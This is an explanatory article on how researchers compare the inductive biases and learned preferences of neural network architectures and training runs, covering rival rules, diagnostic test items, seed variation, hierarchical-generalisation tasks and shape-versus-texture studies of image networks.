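# Comparing inductive biases across neural network architectures and training runs

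## Inductive biases, learned preferences and training runs

An inductive bias is whatever, apart from the data, makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Any system that learns from examples needs one, because the examples don't cover every case it will meet. In a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights), the bias can come from the architecture (how the network's units connect), the initial weights, or the optimiser (the routine that adjusts the weights to reduce error on the training examples). Cognitive scientists care about these biases because they use networks as models of human learning. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue that poor knowledge of the biases limits what anyone can conclude from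 such models. Engineers care because two networks can score the same on a standard test but behave differently on kinds of input the test left out.

### The red square

Suppose a learner is trained on pictures of red circles, all labelled A, and blue squares, all labelled B, and is then shown a red square. It will answer A if it has learned to classify by colour and B if it has learned to classify by shape. Both rules fit every training picture, and more red circles and blue squares would not distinguish them, so the learner's answer, if it is consistent and not a guess, reveals its inductive bias. Rules that fit the same training data but predict different answers on some new inputs are rival rules. A test input on which they disagree, such as the red square, is a diagnostic item.

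*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of what the word "bias" means in AI, quotes Mitchell's old definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. Mitchell called the set of possible generalisations the "version space" and pointed out that consistency with the examples is never enough to choose among them. A learner that refused to go beyond its examples could not make predictions about new cases. The review cautions that although some bias is necessary, not every bias is an improvement, because the version space also contains a generalisation that gets every new case wrong.

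*Bias and the Quantification of Stability* gives a more operational definition, which helps with measurement. A learner is biased toward one concept over another if it prefers the first when the training data support both equally. The note also describes Schaffer's idea for grading the strength of a bias, in which a strongly biased learner adopts the less favoured concept only when that concept is substantially more accurate. In the red square example, an experimenter could add red squares labelled B to the training set, a few at a time, and count how many it takes before a colour-following learner switches to shape.

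*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) quantifies how much inductive bias a task requires for a learner to generalise well. It defines this amount as the information needed to specify the well-generalising hypotheses, beyond what the training data supply. If the colour rule and the shape rule were the only candidates, equally probable, and one of them were right, the missing information would be one bit.

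Real networks show the effect on datasets almost as small as the toy example's. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023) trained a two-layer network and an eight-layer network on the same three data points, and the two generalised differently. They also treat changing the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) or the starting weights as changing the inductive bias. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) states that the architecture determines which functions a network can compute and the optimiser selects one of them.

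The phrase "the inductive bias of transformers" is shorthand, and it is sometimes misleading. Bencomo and colleagues gave four architectures ten labelled examples of a concept such as "red and striped". Networks that started from random weights reached between about 78% and 84% accuracy on pictures, depending on the architecture. When meta-learning had first tuned the starting weights and step sizes on many related tasks, all four architectures scored between 93.5% and 94.6%. On this task, most of the apparent difference between architectures depended on where training started. Meta-learning did not equalise the architectures on every task tried, and all of them generalised poorly on problems far from those used for the tuning.

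### Learned preferences

Training data are seldom as evenly balanced as the red circles and blue squares. If the training set had also contained a few hundred red squares, nearly all labelled A, a network trained on it would very likely answer A to a new red square. That answer would reflect the data at least as much as the network's bias. A trained network's learned preference is the tendency it shows when two cues or rules conflict. This preference reflects both the data and the inductive bias, and a behavioural test on a finished network measures only their combined effect.

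Training data can strongly affect what a network prefers. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports tests of whether small convolutional networks (networks that scan an image with the same local filters everywhere) match objects by shape, colour or texture. An untrained network matched by shape 38% of the time, by colour 42% and by texture 20%. Training on categories defined by shape or by colour produced a preference for that feature, but the colour preference took less data to establish. That difference is a better clue to the inductive bias than either preference alone, although it may also depend on how the experimenters drew the objects. With textures drawn differently, even an untrained network favoured shape.

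Much of the literature calls both things "inductive bias", as the title of that 2018 paper does. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sort unfamiliar objects by shape or by colour. They write that the predictive properties a network discovers in its data are, in effect, the ones it has an inductive bias for, and they attribute the bias to the architecture and the dataset together. The preference for shape they measured, which varied in strength between runs of equal accuracy, is a learned preference in the sense used here.

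The double usage has some justification. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) sets out a theory of learners that acquire their bias from a family of related tasks, and Gordon and desJardins describe the shift from one bias to another as a search in its own right. Whether something is an inductive bias or a learned preference depends on what one counts as "the data". The networks of Ritter and colleagues had to attach a new label to an object after a single example. Everything they had learned from ImageNet came from outside that example, so it can fairly be called an inductive bias, but it is a learned preference if the data includes the whole course of training from random weights. Comparisons between architectures mostly concern this second case, where the useful evidence is a difference in preference between networks that learned from the same data, since the shared data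 alone cannot account for it.

### Runs and seeds

A training procedure is everything that determines how a network is trained except the random seed: the architecture, data, optimiser, settings and length of training. A run is one execution of a training procedure and produces one trained network. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run. It sets the starting point of the random number generator, a formula that produces numbers with no visible pattern but always gives the same series from the same starting point.

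The seed controls different things in different studies. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find objects on small maps, and the seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random element in the agent's actions during training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) adapts an existing language model by training small added matrices, and the seed sets the starting values of some of those matrices and the order of the data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists other things a seed could control: random distortions of the training images, dropout (which randomly switches off units), the split of the data into training and test sets, and the search for good settings. Varying either of the last two amounts to changing the procedure, because a new split changes the training data and a new search can change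 the settings.

Language models are often trained in two stages, a long general pretraining and then a short fine-tuning for one task, so researchers must decide what counts as one run. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) counts one pretraining seed with one fixed fine-tuning seed as a run, because five fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network are not five independent results.

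A different seed can matter even when the procedure is the same, because training consists of many small corrections. Each correction depends on the weights left by the previous ones, so an early difference can grow. In an extreme test reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), the experimenters kept every source of randomness fixed and changed a single first-layer weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number can register. The resulting change in the trained network's accuracy was about 260 million times as large as the initial change to the weight. They concluded that any source of randomness will produce at least this much variation between networks if it alters the weights at all, and a new seed alters every weight.

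Some of the resulting differences concern the same choice that the red square poses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. They repeated the training 100 times, changing only the seed, which fixed the initial weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference, although they could still navigate the maze. When offered a green line and the yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. The likely explanation is that a screen makes yellow from red and green light, and each agent had learned to detect the line mainly through one of these two colour channels, neither of which the task favoured.

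Repeating a run with the same seed gives the same network if everything else stays the same, according to *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022). Reveron-Fonseca obtained identical weights, bit for bit, on one laptop processor, but the condition is hard to meet on other hardware. PyTorch is a widely used training library, and the *Reproducibility* page of its documentation does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between ordinary processors and graphics processors, even with identical seeds. Graphics processors carry out many operations in parallel, and these can finish in a different order each time, as *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) explains. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a sum taken in another order may differ in its last digit, and a difference that small was enough to change the outcome of the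 one-bit experiment. PyTorch can force repeatable versions of some operations, but these are often slower.

### Three levels of claim

Because one training procedure can yield many different networks, a claim such as "it prefers colour" needs to specify whether "it" is a single network, a procedure or an architecture. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw the main distinction in *The MultiBERTs*. An experiment on a single trained model, which they call the artifact, supports conclusions about that model, but those conclusions may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They studied BERT, a language model that thousands of papers had reported on, mostly using a few publicly released copies. They trained 25 new copies, each of which took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. That computing time partly explains why others had used only one. A claim about an architecture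 is broader still, because the same architecture can be trained with many different procedures.

| The claim is about | Example | What the study must sample |
|---|---|---|
| This trained network | "This network answers by colour on most red squares." | Items |
| This training procedure | "Networks trained in this way usually answer by colour, whatever the seed." | Items and runs |
| This architecture under many procedures | "Convolutional networks usually answer by colour, across the common ways of training them." | Items, runs and procedures |

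Testing one network on ten thousand more red squares will measure its preference very precisely, but won't show what the next seed would have produced. Ramanauskas and Şimşek draw the same conclusion from their own agents, and warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold for one trained copy and fail after retraining with another seed. Similarly, more runs of one procedure do not show what a different learning rate would have done. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* describes two public collections of trained networks that illustrate the trade-off between runs and configurations. One holds 1,000 runs of a small convolutional network under a single configuration, which is ample for a claim about that procedure. The other covers 128 configurations with ten seeds each, and is a better basis for a claim that should hold across settings.

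The top level, the training procedure, is also the hardest to sample fairly. Twenty randomly generated seeds are a fair sample of all possible seeds, but nobody has a comparable list of all sensible ways to train a transformer. A study can therefore support claims about an architecture only across the range of training procedures it tested. Bencomo and colleagues went further than most. They tried 16 combinations of depth and width for each architecture, kept the best performer, and repeated the process with ten seeds, for 430 meta-trained models in all. But they used the same optimiser for all the meta-training.

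### Why test accuracy cannot decide between the rules

A standard test uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. For the learner with the coloured shapes, these are more red circles and blue squares, and the colour rule and the shape rule both score 100% on them. Any two rules that agree on every test item have the same accuracy on the test, however differently they behave on other inputs.

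Including a few diagnostic items in a test barely helps to distinguish two rules by accuracy. Their accuracies can differ by at most the share of items on which the rules disagree, so 50 diagnostic items in a test of 10,000 allow a gap of at most half a percentage point. Changing only the seed can produce a gap of that size. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a study by Picard in which the best and worst of 50 seeds of one standard image network differed by 0.5 points on ImageNet. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy therefore could not tell whether two networks had learned different rules or one had a luckier seed.

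*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports an experiment in which the training images carried two cues to the right answer, a symbol and a pattern. A network with 100 hidden units scored 97% on test images with both cues, 96% on images with only the pattern, and 33% on images with only the symbol. The symbol was learnable, since the same kind of network reached 100% on it when the training images contained nothing else. A network that relied on the symbol could also have scored 97% on images with both cues, so identifying the cue it used required testing it on images with only one.

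## Stating the hypothesis and its rivals

In the experiment with the symbol and the pattern, the experimenters knew which two rules to compare because they had put both cues into the images. To compare networks trained on ordinary data, researchers first have to list the candidate rules, including the one the networks are supposed to follow and every plausible rival. They then build diagnostic items on which those rules give different answers.

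Ritter and colleagues describe a simple version of this step. The experimenter picks a property that people can judge, such as an object's shape, predicts how a network relying on it would respond to certain inputs, and makes those inputs. But a response that fits the hypothesis is evidence for it only if the rival hypotheses predict a different one.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, use a quiz question to illustrate how many rivals a hypothesis can have. If f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 8 if f doubles its input, 7 if f adds three, and 6 if f always gives 6. Any other number is possible too, because some function gives 6 for 3 and that number for 4. No list of rivals can be complete, so the experimenter has to judge which rules a network might plausibly learn.

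### Ambiguous training sets and conflict tests

One way to compare rival rules is to train new networks on data that fit all of them. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this with English questions in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*. For example, the statement "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A network could form this question with a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or with a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. "The dog that can swim will bark" is a diagnostic item, because the linear rule moves "can" and the hierarchical rule moves "will". Every architectural feature they varied affected how the networks generalised, but only a tree-shaped architecture consistently favoured the hierarchical rule on both of their tasks.

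An ambiguous training set can be as small as one example. *Identity Crisis* (2019) reports that when image networks were trained on a single example to reproduce their input, whether they memorised or generalised depended greatly on their architecture. Kharitonov and Chaabouni also used single examples, in one task pairing a string of a's with a string of b's twice as long. Suppose the training example is ten a's and twenty b's, and the test input is twelve a's. A network that doubles would output 24 b's, one that adds ten would output 22, and one that repeats the memorised output would output 20.

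They trained three kinds of network on this task, with 100 seeds each. Transformers process all the symbols of a sequence together and use attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight each symbol should give to the others. Convolutional networks apply filters along the sequence. LSTMs read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, and can have attention added. The transformers and convolutional networks repeated the memorised output in every run. The behaviour of the LSTMs with attention depended on the length of the example. After an example with twenty a's, 98% of runs doubled; after one with five a's, 97% repeated the memorised output; and after one with ten a's, the runs were split among all three rules.

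As with the red square, the choice reveals an inductive bias, but the bias need not come from the architecture. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five training objectives (the quantities that training tries to improve) on five datasets. Only language modelling, which means predicting the next word, consistently led transformers to generalise hierarchically. The LSTM results also suggest that a preference found with one ambiguous training set may not hold with another.

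The alternative is a conflict test, which gives an already trained network items on which two cues point to different answers. Ritter and colleagues tested shape against colour. Each item had a probe object, a second object with the same shape and a third with the same colour. One of the researchers assembled 30 items from image searches in about two days. Other researchers have tested shape against texture. Conflict tests need fewer resources than training, and they may be the only option for a large model that outsiders cannot retrain.

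However, a conflict test measures only a learned preference. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) points out that if a language model trained on vast amounts of text treats sentences hierarchically, the cause could be either an inductive bias or the training sentences that only a hierarchical rule fits. Rivals are also harder to list for such a model, because nobody can check a candidate rule against its entire training set.

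Some experiments combine the two approaches. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used question examples that always fitted both rules, but varied how many of the other training sentences encouraged one rule or the other, and trained 80 seeds for each configuration. This can show how the preference changes as the data encourage one rule more strongly.

### Four strings and two rules

Kharitonov and Chaabouni based their claim about hierarchical bias on a task with only four training examples, each a string of nine symbols with a one-symbol answer.

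| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| aaaaaaaaa | a |
| aaaabaaaa | b |
| bbbbbbbbb | b |
| bbbbabbbb | a |

The researchers considered two rules. The hierarchical rule treats the string as matching pairs nested around a centre, and outputs the middle symbol. The linear rule outputs the fifth symbol. Both rules give the same output for a string of nine symbols, so the researchers tested the networks on strings of the same form with lengths from 5 to 13.

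The paper scored each architecture by its share of runs in perfect agreement with a rule, meaning runs that answer every test item as the rule predicts. A run that misses one item therefore counts the same as a run that misses them all. All the convolutional runs followed the linear rule perfectly. Among the transformers, 69% followed the hierarchical rule perfectly, as did 30% of the LSTMs with attention and 5% of those without. The paper concluded that transformers, and to a lesser degree LSTMs, have a hierarchical bias, which linguists have long thought important in how children learn syntax.

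The measure is strict and easy to understand. With two possible answers per item, a run that guessed at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given rule on 20 out of 20 items. Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out that the measure gives no credit for following a rule imperfectly and can't compare two rules if most runs follow a third.

They therefore added a second measure, description length. This is roughly the information needed to communicate a rule's answers to someone who has the same learner and retrains it as the answers arrive. Less information is needed when the rule suits the learner. For transformers, the hierarchical answers took about 5 units and the linear answers about 35, so the two measures agreed. But both measures compared the same two rules on the same strings, and neither could have detected a third rule that gave the same answers as one of those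 rules.

### A third rule

Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed that the four training strings also fit a counting rule, which outputs the least frequent of the symbols that occur in the string. In the original test strings, the odd symbol, if there was one, was always in the middle. The middle symbol and the rarest symbol were therefore always the same, so a run that learned the counting rule would have scored as perfectly hierarchical.

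Wilson and Frank trained the same kinds of network with the same settings, again with 100 seeds per architecture, but their test strings also had the odd symbol in other positions. The table gives the share of runs that agreed perfectly with each rule on both tests.

| Architecture | Original test: hierarchical | Original test: linear | Extended test: hierarchical | Extended test: linear | Extended test: counting |
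|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No transformer followed the hierarchical rule perfectly on the new test, which distinguished that rule from counting. The finding about convolutional networks still holds, because the original strings already distinguished the linear rule from both of the others. The fall from 100% to 84% is not good evidence of a weaker bias, because the two tests used different items and perfect agreement may have been harder to reach on the new ones.

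The LSTMs scored zero on perfect agreement with all three rules, but this measure hid a clear tendency to follow the hierarchical rule over the linear one. On items where those two rules disagree, the LSTMs mostly gave the hierarchical answer, with a median of 87.5% without attention and 75% with it.

### Identifying a rule from two items

Two short strings distinguish the three rules. In "baaaa" the middle and fifth symbols are both a, but the rarest is b. In "aabaa" the middle and rarest symbols are both b, but the fifth is a.

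| Rule | Answer to "baaaa" | Answer to "aabaa" |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (middle symbol) | a | b |
| Linear (fifth symbol) | a | a |
| Counting (rarest symbol) | b | b |
| None of the three | b | a |

Telling the three rules apart requires both strings, because the first separates only counting from the other two and the second separates only the linear rule.

A network that answers b and then a fits none of the three rules. On a single pair of strings this could be a chance error, but if it happens consistently on strings of this kind, the network is following an unlisted rule. One candidate is "output the fifth symbol from the end". In a string of nine, that symbol is also the fifth from the start, so this rule fits all four training examples. In a string of five, it is the first symbol, so the rule gives b for "baaaa" and a for "aabaa".

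With two possible answers per item, k items can produce at most 2ᵏ patterns, so two items can separate at most four rules. Leftover patterns are useful because an unlisted rule may produce one of them and so be detected. But an unlisted rule may also produce the same pattern as a listed one. For example, the rule "output the symbol that differs from both its neighbours, or the last symbol if there is none" fits the four training strings and answers a, b, just as the hierarchical rule does. A third item, "abaaa", separates them, because the hierarchical rule answers a, the middle symbol, while the other rule answers b. More items can eliminate more rivals, but no finite set eliminates all of them.

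### Rules that nobody expected

Wilson and Frank then tested whether richer training data would make the networks hierarchical. They first trained on 40 strings of varying length, which the linear rule no longer fits, and all 100 transformer runs counted perfectly. In another version, they added brackets to mark the nesting, so that "babab" became "[b[a[b]a]b]". With the brackets, 74% of the convolutional runs chose the middle symbol on every test item, while 70% of the transformer runs still counted. But an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the brackets had introduced a new rival rule, which is to output the symbol with an opening bracket just before it and a closing bracket just after it. A network can apply that rule without tracking the nesting, and Wilson and Frank suspect the convolutional networks did this.

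In a later experiment, some networks followed neither of the two rules being compared. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data: one required equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other required proper nesting. The diagnostic items were strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but incorrect nesting. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule perfectly, and only three followed the nesting rule perfectly. Another 18 instead answered "true" whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

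Those 18 networks agreed with one another on almost every item, so they were not undecided between the two expected rules, although their overall rate of about 55% nesting answers could suggest that. The first-symbol rule gets about half of the false training examples wrong. Since these networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, they must have used something else there and the first symbol only on unfamiliar strings. That combination is technically a rule that fits the training data, but few people would have listed it as a candidate.

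The same experiment suggests that Wilson and Frank's result may apply only to very shallow transformers. Of the 66 networks that counted perfectly, 61 had a single layer, and only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned towards counting at all. Wilson and Frank's transformers were also shallow, with one layer for reading the input and one for producing the output. However, the tasks are different enough that this limit is only a guess.

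Some runs may follow no stable rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that on the question task, with some seeds, the network's accuracy on ordinary items was steady throughout training while its answers to diagnostic items swung back and forth. The rule an experimenter records for such a run depends partly on when training stopped.

### A test that shrank

Wilson and Frank's second experiment used another task from Kharitonov and Chaabouni's 2020 paper. The task has 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol, and a modifier meaning "thrice". Networks saw every symbol alone in training, and 6, 24 or 36 of them with the modifier as well, then had to apply the modifier to the remaining symbols. A network that had learned to combine the modifier with a symbol would give the right output symbol three times, while one that had memorised would give it once.

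The share of convolutional runs in perfect agreement with the combining rule rose from 0% to 13% to 75% as the number of "thrice" examples grew. But Wilson and Frank point out that the test also shrank, from 34 items to 16 to 4, and a perfect score is easier on a shorter test. If a run has a 90% chance of following the rule on each item, independently of the others, it will be perfect on 34 items about 3% of the time, on 16 items 19%, and on 4 items 66%. So an unchanged tendency could produce a rise nearly as steep as the reported one. There is other evidence that the tendency did grow. Description length also shifted towards combining, and in Wilson and Frank's own experiment the "thrice" answer became the most common one for convolutional networks as the examples increased.

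To remove the confound, they used 100 symbols and tested every network on the same half of them. Consistent behaviour almost disappeared. Only three of the 300 convolutional runs followed a single pattern throughout, two of them by giving a wrong symbol three times, and no LSTM or transformer was consistent. However, the change also affected training. Thirty-six symbols with the modifier are 90% of 40 but only 36% of 100, so the training data gave weaker evidence that the modifier applied to every symbol.

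The answers varied more than the original two categories allowed, and Wilson and Frank sorted them into 22 forms. Common forms included a wrong symbol repeated three times, and the right symbol once followed by two copies of a wrong one. The LSTMs produced these forms more often than either of the expected answers. Wilson and Frank count the mixed form as a kind of combining because the output depends on both the symbol and the modifier. That is a generous reading, since the wrong symbols came almost entirely from the "thrice" examples in training. When they looked only at the two expected answers, their results broadly matched those of Kharitonov and Chaabouni. Their findings therefore support the original ranking of the two rules more than the claim that networks followed either of them.

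### What to fix before testing

The middle symbol was always the rarest, and one test had 34 items while another had 4. Both facts follow from the design, so finding them didn't require training a network. Writing out each rule's answer to each item would have revealed the first.

For that to work, the rules must be definite enough to compute. The experimenter needs to check each one against the whole training set, along with trivial rivals such as "always give the same answer" or "copy the first symbol". Each must also give an answer on every item. The formula Wilson and Frank print for their extended test also allows strings of four symbols, which have no middle or fifth symbol. The experimenter should leave out such items or decide beforehand how to score them.

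The experimenter chooses the test items next. If two rules predict the same answer on every item, the test can't separate them, and the experimenter must either add items on which they differ or conclude only that one of the two applies. The same items should be used for every network and every condition.

Researchers should also choose the score in advance. The share of runs that agree perfectly with a rule suits a claim that networks follow it exactly. The preference score, which is the share of diagnostic items on which a network answers as one named rule predicts, is better for a claim that networks lean towards that rule. With either score, researchers should include a category for runs that fit no listed rule and keep the raw answers so that someone can test a new rival later.

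The experimenter should also state what result would refute the hypothesis. For example, "transformers trained this way output the middle symbol" could be refuted if most runs output the rarest symbol on strings where the middle symbol is not the rarest. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) shows both the value of this practice and how it can go wrong. Cacioli registered his hypotheses, tests and numerical criteria before training 120 small language models on artificial sentences in which all objects with the same name had the same shape. His main hypothesis, that the models would extend this regularity to new names, required accuracy at least 15 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. The models scored between 51% and 52%.

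By the registered criterion, that is a clear failure. But the test items, as Cacioli describes them, paired a noun the model had never seen with two shape words, and nothing connected the noun to either word. Even a learner that fully expected names to go with shapes would probably have had to guess. Another registered criterion required accuracy in unfamiliar sentence patterns to reach 75% of the accuracy in familiar ones. The models passed because they performed at chance on both, and Cacioli calls that confirmation vacuous. He would have found both problems if he had first scored two imaginary models, one with exactly the hypothesised bias and one that guessed.

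## Measuring the same preference in different models

After listing the rival rules and fixing the test items, an experimenter still has to turn each network's output into an answer, and the answers into a score. Either step, or the choice of pictures or sentences as test items, can create or hide a difference between two models. For example, several groups have used different methods to measure whether image networks prefer shape or texture, and have drawn conflicting conclusions.

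### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, covering 16 everyday categories. They combined these using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. This gave 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. In 80 of them, the shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 that could distinguish a preference for shape from a preference for texture.

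Ten people and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified these images. The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers mapped those classes to the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks gave the shape much less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

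The researchers had kept only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise the original objects. The architecture did not force them to use texture either. ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time after training on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced each picture's texture with that of a random painting.

A year earlier, Ritter and colleagues had found that ImageNet networks prefer shape to colour. The two findings are compatible, because a test with two cues ranks only those two. A network that relies most on texture, less on shape and least on colour will choose shape over colour and texture over shape. A claim that a network "prefers shape" is therefore incomplete unless it names the other cue. The choice of the other cue can also hide a difference between models. A second network that relies most on shape, then texture,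 then colour will also choose shape over colour, but it will differ from the first network in a test of shape against texture.

### Answers that match neither cue

Most later studies use the same score, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes as:

shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Researchers call this number "shape bias", although it measures a learned preference. Shape bias leaves out every image on which the model names a third category, whereas the preference score defined earlier divides by all the diagnostic items. The table compares three imaginary models on 1,200 images.

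| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape score | Shape answers as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 300 | 700 | 0.40 | 17% |
| B | 20 | 30 | 1,150 | 0.40 | 2% |
| C | 200 | 100 | 900 | 0.67 | 17% |

Models A and B have the same shape score, but B named neither the shape nor the texture on 96% of the images. B's score is much less precise because it depends on only 50 answers. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points for B and ±4 for A. Model C named the shape as often as A, and scored higher only because it named the texture less often.

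Two models can have different shape scores even when they name the shape about equally often. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports results on the 1,200 images made by Geirhos and colleagues for several networks, including two vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. One had learned from a larger version of ImageNet, and the other had learned to match pictures with captions before further training on ImageNet. Their shape scores were 45% and 32%, but they named the shape on nearly the same share of all images, 29% and 27%. The shape score counts only the images on which a model names either the shape or the texture, which were 64% of the images for the first model and 83% for the second. The models differed mainly in how often they named the texture, which was on 35% of all images for the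 first and 56% for the second.

The missing answers also limit what we can infer from the score about the full set of images. If model A had been forced to choose between the two cues on the other 700 images, its share of shape answers could have been anywhere from 17% to 75%. For model B, the range is 2% to 98%. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks. When Gavrikov and colleagues tested ResNet-50, it matched neither cue on about a third of the images.

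### Texture in the background

Psychologists test children's shape preference differently. They show a child an unfamiliar object, give it an invented name such as "dax", and ask which of several other objects is also a dax. One of these has the same shape as the first object, and another has the same texture. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the one with the same shape.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted this procedure for networks. Each trial had three images: an anchor, a shape match and a texture match. The researchers passed each image through a network and recorded the image's features, the list of numbers the network computes just before its final classification layer. The network's choice was the match whose features were more similar to the anchor's. Every trial therefore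 gave a shape or texture answer, and none had to be left out.

They suspected that the earlier images exaggerated texture, because style transfer had covered the background as well as the object. On those images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials. As the researchers faded the background to white in steps, every model chose shape more often. With a fully white background, ResNet-50 slightly favoured shape, and the vision transformers chose it in 70% to 80% of trials. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, with the DINO method, chose shape almost every time.

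Removing the background also made the differences between models easier to see. On the original images, most of the trained models strongly favoured texture, so they had less room to differ. The new way of reading out an answer does not explain the shift towards shape, because the researchers found a very similar pattern when they repeated the experiment using the earlier classification method on the models trained with labels.

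The preference for shape could also have come from pixel overlap. In this first experiment, the shape match had the same outline as the anchor, in the same place, so a network could have matched the two without recognising the object. Even an untrained ResNet-50 strongly favoured shape. The researchers therefore resized the objects and moved them to random positions. All the models still chose shape more often than texture, although the strength of the preference varied more between them.

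The last experiment combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures to make 256 objects, and tested all 57,600 possible trials in each condition. The preference for shape was weaker than with familiar objects. All the models favoured shape when the objects were small and centred, but most chose texture more often as the objects got larger, and some ended up favouring it, possibly because a larger object shows more of its texture. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time, as expected by chance, which made it a sensible baseline. The trained ResNet-50 chose shape more often.

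These experiments show that ResNet-50 prefers texture when texture covers the whole image, but not when the same objects appear on a white background. They do not refute the measurements by Geirhos and colleagues, which Tartaglini and colleagues reproduced in a more extreme form.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the earlier conclusion more directly. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict images often includes recognisable pieces of objects, a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also illustrates. They suspect that the test encouraged people to choose by shape, because they answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette. They also argue that a conspicuous cue may determine the network's answer to a conflict image even if the network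 depends more on another cue in ordinary photographs.

They therefore took 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of the 16 categories, and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape too, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

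| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. The vision transformer and the ResNet-50 with modern training had very similar results, so the large gap between the transformer and the basic ResNet-50 can't be attributed to architecture alone.

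The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is partly about definitions. They counted a mass of bottles as a texture, whereas under the other definition the outline of each bottle is local shape. The two studies agree that the basic ResNet-50 does not depend much on overall shape. It kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle.

The claim that local shape matters more than texture is harder to assess because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would probably have lost more accuracy from the shuffle. Comparing models under one alteration is safer because they were all tested on the same altered photographs.

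Shuffling the pieces of an image leaves visible lines where they meet, and these lines may affect some models more than others. To check, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of an 8-by-8 grid on unshuffled photographs. The result fell to 54% for the basic ResNet-50 but only to 91% for ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network. Shuffling on the same grid reduced the results to 7% and 35%, respectively. The lines therefore don't explain the whole effect of shuffling, but they probably explain part of the difference between the two models.

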